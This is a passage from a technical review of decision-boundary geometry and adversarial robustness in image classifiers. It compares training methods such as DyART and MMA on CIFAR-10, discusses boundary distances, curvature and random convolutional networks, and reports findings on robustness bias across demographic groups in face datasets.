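This is never smaller than the highest wrong score, so the resulting "soft" boundary is never farther from the input than the real one. Each search step needs only one gradient, but a training step with 20 search steps took 1,171 milliseconds in one test, compared with 531 for ordinary adversarial training.

On the network with ordinary training, DyART reduced the share of negative speeds among images within 4/255 of the boundary from 29.2% to 15.3%. The table shows accuracies under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, all for the same architecture, WRN-28-10:

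| Training | Ordinary accuracy | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ε, 8/255 | 85.7% | 71.2% | 53.2% | 16.1% |
| TRADES | 82.9% | 70.7% | 54.3% | 21.6% |
| MMA | 83.2% | 64.4% | 44.0% | 13.8% |
| GAIRAT | 86.6% | 64.6% | 38.2% | 7.6% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 84.0% | 69.1% | 50.1% | 17.0% |
| DyART | 85.6% | 71.7% | 54.7% | 20.8% |

MMA training now does worse than fixed-ε training at every limit. The stronger attack, AutoAttack, is probably only part of the reason. Fixed-ε training scored higher here than in the tests by Ding and colleagues, even against this attack, so the larger network and newer training settings must have helped it, but MMA training did not benefit in the same way.

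At 8/255, DyART beat fixed-ε training by 1.5 points and TRADES by 0.4. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it reached 18.0% at 8/255, against 16.5% for fixed-ε training and 17.8% for the best competing method.

Giving more weight to inputs nearer the boundary may contribute little to these results. With the CIFAR-10 settings α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255, an input just inside r₀ receives 83% of the weight of an input on the decision boundary. Setting α to 0, which gives all inputs within r₀ the same weight, left robust accuracy at 8/255 practically unchanged (54.8%).

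The choice of r₀ matters more. In a run with r₀ = 32/255 and other settings also changed, robust accuracy at 16/255 rose to 26.3%, while ordinary accuracy fell to 81.5%. DyART has no fixed ε, but its user still has to decide which distances matter by choosing r₀.

### Enlarging the linear regions

MMA training and DyART both rely on an attack to find the nearest boundary point, and the attack may miss it. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) avoids this search by training networks for which the linearised distance is more often exact.

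The linearised distance is exact if it does not exceed the distance from x to the edge of the affine piece around it. Within the piece, the input z of each hidden unit is affine, and the edge lies where some unit's z reaches zero. By the linear distance formula, the distance to the edge is

d_B(x) = min over all hidden units of |z(x)| / ‖∇z(x)‖*.

Let d_D(x) be the linearised distance with a minus sign if the prediction is wrong. The training penalty is

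max(0, 1 − d_B(x)/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D(x)/γ_D),

where γ_B and γ_D are the desired distances. Pushing the edges outward enlarges the region in which the network is linear, and the other term moves the decision boundary away from correctly classified inputs.

The one-dimensional classifier f(x) = 1 + ReLU(x) − 5·ReLU(x − 1) shows why both terms are necessary. At x = 0.5, the linearised distance is 1.5 but the true distance is 1.0. With γ_B = γ_D = 1.2, the decision-boundary term is zero, although the input is closer to the decision boundary than desired. The nearest edge of the linear region is 0.5 away, so the other term gives a penalty of 0.58.

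Training penalizes several of the nearest region edges and class boundaries at once, then gradually concentrates on the closest. Moving more edges and boundaries in each update speeds up training. Larger regions also make the networks easier to verify.

Croce and colleagues report that they could compute the exact boundary distance for up to 99% of test points, depending on the dataset. They also report better upper and lower bounds on robustness than with adversarial training alone, which often produced networks without useful guarantees. Ding and colleagues pointed out that the method works only for ReLU networks and had so far improved robustness only to small perturbations.

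### The current standing of adversarial training

Training against perturbations of a fixed size remains the standard that other methods have to beat. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) describes adversarial training as widely considered the state-of-the-art defence, although the works it cites for this are from 2020 and 2021. In the 2026 comparison by Scionis and colleagues, networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations ranked at or near the top for that norm.

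Extra training data has improved robustness more than the choice between these methods has. When Xu, Sun and colleagues added 10 million images from a generative model, DyART's robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 54.7% to 63.9%, and its ordinary accuracy rose from 85.6% to 93.7%. The gain in robust accuracy is about six times DyART's lead over fixed-ε training without the added images. They did not train a fixed-ε network on the same images under the same conditions, so whether DyART would keep its lead is unclear. They also used a shorter training schedule than earlier work with generated images, which may have limited DyART's accuracy.

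## How far the boundary lies in trained networks

In an ordinary image classifier, the nearest boundary point is usually too close to the image for a person to see the difference. Paiton and colleagues measured this distance for two ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one ordinarily and one adversarially with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. They chose 100 test images, ten per class, that both networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the predicted class, then for the smallest one perpendicular to it, and continued until they had 50 mutually perpendicular perturbations.

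The table shows how many of the 100 images needed a perturbation longer than a given ℓ2 norm, in the nearest direction and in the tenth nearest:

| ℓ2 norm | Ordinary, nearest | Ordinary, tenth | Adversarial, nearest | Adversarial, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

The median distance is therefore between 0.1 and 0.25 for the ordinary network and between 0.5 and 1 for the adversarially trained one. Like most distances in this section, these are upper bounds found by a search. A perturbation of norm 0.1, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by less than half of one brightness level out of 255.

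### Many directions lead to the boundary

A flat boundary would have few such directions. With two classes and a linear score, the shortest perturbation is parallel to the weight vector, and any perturbation perpendicular to it leaves the score unchanged. With ten classes there are nine score differences, so an exact search without pixel limits would find at most nine perpendicular directions. Finding the boundary nearby in fifty perpendicular directions suggests that it bends around the image.

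The average distance grew quickly over the first few directions and then more slowly. Paiton and colleagues also sampled 100 random directions within the space spanned by the perturbations and located the boundary along each by binary search. The distances mostly varied smoothly between the original directions, although in a few cases the boundary was much farther away. They conclude that the boundary is close throughout a large subspace, which contradicts Szegedy and colleagues' idea that adversarial examples are isolated.

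The subspace is large only in a relative sense, since its 50 dimensions are less than 2% of the input space's 3,072. The researchers discarded boundary points with invalid pixel values, which left at least 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and 60% for the other. The discarded points probably tend to be farther away, so the reported distances between the original directions may be too small.

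Paiton and colleagues measured curvature in networks with a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, because curvature depends on second derivatives. They examined ten boundary points around each of 50 images. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, both near the class-changing perturbations and between pairs of test images. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also found low curvature in an adversarially trained network.

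Paiton and colleagues repeated the distance measurements on WideResNet-70-16, a larger architecture. With ordinary training, the boundary was nearly the same distance away in both architectures. With adversarial training, it was somewhat farther away in the larger network, but this difference was much smaller than the one between ordinary and adversarial training. They conclude that the training method matters more than architecture or test accuracy. The evidence is fairly narrow, because both architectures are residual networks.

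On MNIST the distances were much larger. About 98% of the images were within a distance of 2 from the ordinary network's boundary, while 70% were farther than 2 from the adversarially trained network's boundary. Five training runs with different random seeds gave similar results, and the distances varied less between runs than between images.

### The volume of the boundary

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, measured the size of a network's decision boundary rather than its distance from each image. In a square with sides of length 1, the points within 0.01 of a straight boundary of length 1 form a strip 0.02 wide, which covers 2% of the square. For a winding boundary of length 3, the share is about 6%. The share of random points that fall near the boundary is therefore roughly proportional to its length. In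 a d-dimensional image space, the boundary is a surface of d − 1 dimensions, and the same method estimates its volume.

Burfitt and colleagues sampled points from the whole input space, around the training data, and around points near the boundary between training classes. They tested each point with the fast gradient sign method, using a small ℓ∞ limit. They also varied dropout, which switches off random units during training. In convolutional networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a smaller boundary volume was associated with higher accuracy. In fully connected networks, the relation varied between datasets.

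A missed class change makes the estimated volume too small. The researchers found this problem far from the boundary in networks trained for a long time, because many gradients there were zero. A small volume also doesn't imply a large boundary distance, since a flat boundary can have little volume and still pass very close to every image.

### How the distance changes during training

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, trained convolutional and fully connected networks, mainly on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. After each epoch, they used DeepFool to estimate the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances to the decision boundary for 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images.

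Before training, the images were very close to the boundary. The average distance jumped during the first epoch and then declined, quickly at first and more slowly later, while accuracy kept improving. The distance was about the same for training and test images. Mickisch and colleagues doubt that overfitting explains the decline, because the test error was also falling. Limited network capacity is also an unlikely explanation, because the same architectures kept larger distances under adversarial training. On MNIST, adversarial training nearly doubled the average ℓ2 distance, even though it used ℓ∞ perturbations, and the average rose slightly as training continued.

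Lyu and Li found that longer training made a network more robust, which seems to contradict this decline. But the earliest network in their comparison already had a training loss of 10⁻¹⁰, while Mickisch and colleagues mostly studied the first 40 epochs of more ordinary training. The distance may fall while a network is still learning to classify and rise slowly much later. The error in DeepFool's distance estimates may also change during training, and Mickisch and colleagues recommend checking their results with stronger attacks or verification.

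With both kinds of training, misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. The researchers suggest that the loss penalizes mistakes and so pulls the boundary towards misclassified images. When the boundary passes one of these images, the prediction becomes correct but the distance is still small, which lowers the average for correctly classified images. This explains only part of the decline, since the distances of correctly classified images also fell more generally.

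### Why a random direction takes a longer perturbation

For a linear classifier with score w·x + b, a perturbation of length t in a unit direction v changes the score by t·w·v. If θ is the angle between v and w, this equals t‖w‖₂ cos θ. To reach the boundary, the change must cancel the score. When v points towards the boundary, the required length is therefore

t = |w·x + b| / (‖w‖₂ |cos θ|) = ρ(x) / |cos θ|.

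The component of the unit vector v along w is cos θ. The squares of v's d components add up to 1, and if v is random, no direction is special, so cos²θ averages 1/d and |cos θ| is typically about 1/√d. Half of all random directions point away from the boundary and never reach it. In the other half, the perturbation typically has to be about √d times as long as the smallest one that reaches the boundary, or about 55 times as long for CIFAR-10.

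This calculation explains the large gap between random and adversarial perturbations in Fawzi and colleagues' linear SVM experiment, but it does not imply that ρ(x) is small. A perturbation in a typical random direction must have length 5.5 to reach the boundary if ρ(x) is 0.1, and length 55 if ρ(x) is 1.

If the perturbation is restricted to a random k-dimensional subspace, the projection of w/‖w‖₂ onto that subspace has an average squared length of k/d. The perturbation then needs a length of about √(d/k) times ρ(x) to reach the boundary.

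### Short distances along useful features

In a trained network, some directions lead to the boundary much sooner than others. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, argued that the short directions contain the features that separate the classes. They tested this with artificial inputs of 100 dimensions, where one direction separated two classes perfectly and the other 99 contained only noise. They trained a network with ten hidden layers and used a version of DeepFool that searches only within chosen directions:

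| Directions searched | Median distance | Middle 90% of distances |
|---|---|---|
| The separating direction | 2.5 | 1.7 to 3.2 |
| All 99 perpendicular dimensions | 12.4 | 4.9 to 31.6 |
| A random 3-dimensional subspace | 27.9 | 17.2 to 80.6 |
| A random 3-dimensional subspace perpendicular to the separating direction | 102.0 | 30.7 to 229.5 |

Training had made the network mostly insensitive to the noise. For the random subspace, the linear formula predicts a distance of √(100/3) × 2.5 ≈ 14, about half the measured value. The experiment used one fixed subspace, which may have overlapped less than average with the separating direction.

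For photographs, nobody knows in advance which features separate the classes, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues divided images into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies describe broad patches of light and dark, and high frequencies describe fine detail. In networks for MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close in the low frequencies and far in the high ones. In a CIFAR-10 network, the distances were more even across frequencies.

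These differences could come from the architecture rather than the data. To test this, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the altered images. On MNIST and ImageNet, the short distances largely moved to the high frequencies, so these distances depend on the information in the images.

They also removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. The resulting network had very large distances to the boundary in those frequencies, and its accuracy on the original test images was only about 3 points lower. A network trained on the original images classified only 27% of the filtered ones correctly. It had boundaries in the high frequencies, so removing those frequencies often changed its prediction.

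Adversarial training increased the distances most in the high frequencies, although the perturbations used in training on CIFAR-10 were mainly low-frequency. The small changes to the training images apparently caused the network to ignore features it would otherwise have used. The researchers also perturbed 100 training images with DeepFool and briefly continued training a ResNet-18. The boundary moved much farther from those 100 images in the direction of the original perturbations, but changed much less around other images. Test accuracy remained at 90%.

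DeepFool's errors make the exact ratios uncertain. The experiments with swapped and filtered frequencies are stronger evidence, because changing the data had a large effect on the distances.

### Random convolutional networks

A boundary can be close to an input even before the network has learned any features. For a linear classifier with a random weight vector w and no intercept, the distance from a d-dimensional input x to the boundary is ‖x‖₂ · |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between w and x. This distance is typically about ‖x‖₂/√d.

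Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a similar result for convolutional networks with two classes and random Gaussian weights. For any fixed input with entries between −1 and 1, with probability at least 95% over the choice of weights, one gradient step of bounded length changes the predicted class. The bound depends on the number of layers and the activation function but not on the input dimension d. If most entries are well away from zero, ‖x‖₂ is proportional to √d, so the step length is of order

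‖x‖₂/√d.

The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, a sufficiently large image, and layers that do not widen too much from one to the next. The activation function must have a continuous second derivative, which excludes ReLU but allows smooth versions of it. An earlier proof for convolutional networks needed longer perturbations and gave no method for finding them.

The main idea of the proof is that the score is small while its gradient is not. With high probability, three statements hold for some constants a and C:

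- The score at x is at most a in absolute value.
- The gradient at x has a norm of at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient norm is therefore at least 2C/3 throughout this ball. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C changes the score by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the score changes sign. Daniely and Mehalel then extend the argument to a single step. The gradient is stable because, in a large image, each unit contributes little to it.

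The theorem agrees with the small distances that Mickisch and colleagues found before training, although it does not cover all of their networks. It does not determine the distances in trained networks, because training may produce weights that are among the exceptions. For example, suppose the positive input is (1, 1, …, 1) and the negative one is (−1, −1, …, −1), with d = 3,072. For a random linear classifier, the median distance from either input to the boundary is about 0.67. The SVM's weight vector w is parallel to the positive input, and its boundary is √d, or about 55, from each input.

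The DeepFool results of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues allow a rough comparison with trained networks, since they give the perturbation's norm as a share of the image's norm. For random weights, this share should be of order 1/√d:

| Data | 1/√d | Mean share in two trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.036 | 0.11 and 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.018 | 0.023 and 0.030 |
| ImageNet | about 0.0026 | 0.0019 and 0.0027 |

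On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the trained networks' distances were close to 1/√d times the image norm. This may be a coincidence, because the theorem does not specify the constant that multiplies ‖x‖₂/√d. The three tasks differ in difficulty as well as dimension, so the table can't show that dimension caused the decrease.

### Whether the data force the boundary to be close

When a network assigns two images to different classes, at least one of them is no farther from the boundary than half the distance between them. Small boundary distances would therefore be unavoidable if images of different classes were nearly identical. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* checked whether they are in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and a subset of ImageNet by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. Apart from a handful of very noisy examples, the classes were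 far enough apart for a classifier to resist the usual perturbations on all of these images. So the boundary does not have to be as close to the images as it is in ordinary networks.

A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image can be inaccurate on new images even when the classes are well separated. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to another class than to its own. Suppose a new picture of a cat is at distance 6 from the nearest dog in the training set and at distance 9 from the nearest cat. The classifier will label the cat a dog.

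Training can also produce a close boundary when a much more distant one would be equally accurate. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built data with two useful features. Along one, a single threshold separates the classes, but each class is only ε from the middle. Along the other, the classes alternate in bands 10 apart, so a boundary halfway between neighbouring bands would be 5 from every example.

When ε was below 0.2, the network used the alternating bands. Above 0.5, it switched abruptly to the single threshold, which brought the boundary to within about ε of the examples. Accuracy on new inputs was 100% in both cases. The researchers suspect that training tends to produce boundaries that leave examples of the same class connected by straight paths, even when this puts the boundary closer to the examples.

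It is still unclear how far the decision boundary can lie from real photographs without a loss of accuracy. In the comparison by Paiton and colleagues, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a median distance at least twice that of the ordinary one, but its test accuracy was 90.8% instead of 95.3%.

### Differences between groups of people

An average distance can hide large differences between groups. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) say a classifier has robustness bias if its decision boundary is significantly closer to one group than to the others. They illustrate this with two boundaries that both classify every example correctly, so comparing the groups' accuracies would not reveal the bias. With the first boundary, an attacker can change the predictions for 70% of one group and 30% of the other. With the second, the same perturbation limit lets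 the attacker change the predictions for 30% of each group.

They plot a separate robustness curve for each group and compare the areas under the curves. A group's area depends on its accuracy as well as on its examples' distances to the decision boundary. If a classifier correctly classifies 90% of one group and 80% of another, and those examples have the same distribution of distances in both groups, the second group's area is 11% smaller.

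Nanda and colleagues studied CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100, and two sets of face photographs, Adience and UTKFace. The classifiers predicted age groups from the faces. The researchers consider this task flawed and the face datasets' gender and ethnicity categories too simple, and they use both only to demonstrate the problem.

They first trained logistic regression, for which they could calculate exact distances. The median distance was 0.40 on CIFAR-10, 0.38 on Adience, 0.12 on UTKFace and 0.10 on CIFAR-100. On UTKFace, the boundary was closer to faces labelled Black than to the rest, but there was no similar difference for faces labelled female. On Adience, the difference for faces labelled female was minor.

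For neural networks, the distances were estimated with DeepFool and with Carlini and Wagner's attack. These estimates don't always correctly identify which groups are less robust. Across 151 groups, defined by class or by a personal attribute, each attack matched the exact calculation on the direction of the difference in 125 cases (83%). Certified radii from randomized smoothing, which apply only to the smoothed classifier, matched it in 101 cases (67%). Across five standard networks, the two attacks agreed in 708 of 755 comparisons.

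On UTKFace, faces labelled Black and faces aged 40 to 60 were less robust than the rest in every fully trained network, while faces labelled Asian and those under 15 were more robust. This consistency suggests the data are part of the cause. The model also matters, since results for ages 15 to 25 and over 60 varied between networks. In one example, an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5 changed the predicted age group of a Black woman but not that of a white man.

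Some of these differences appeared early in training. After one epoch, the direction of the difference matched that in the final network in 637 of 755 comparisons with one attack and 621 with the other. Networks pretrained on ImageNet showed differences on UTKFace after that epoch, while a network trained only on UTKFace showed almost none. Nanda and colleagues also tried penalizing the difference between groups during training and report that this can reduce robustness bias.
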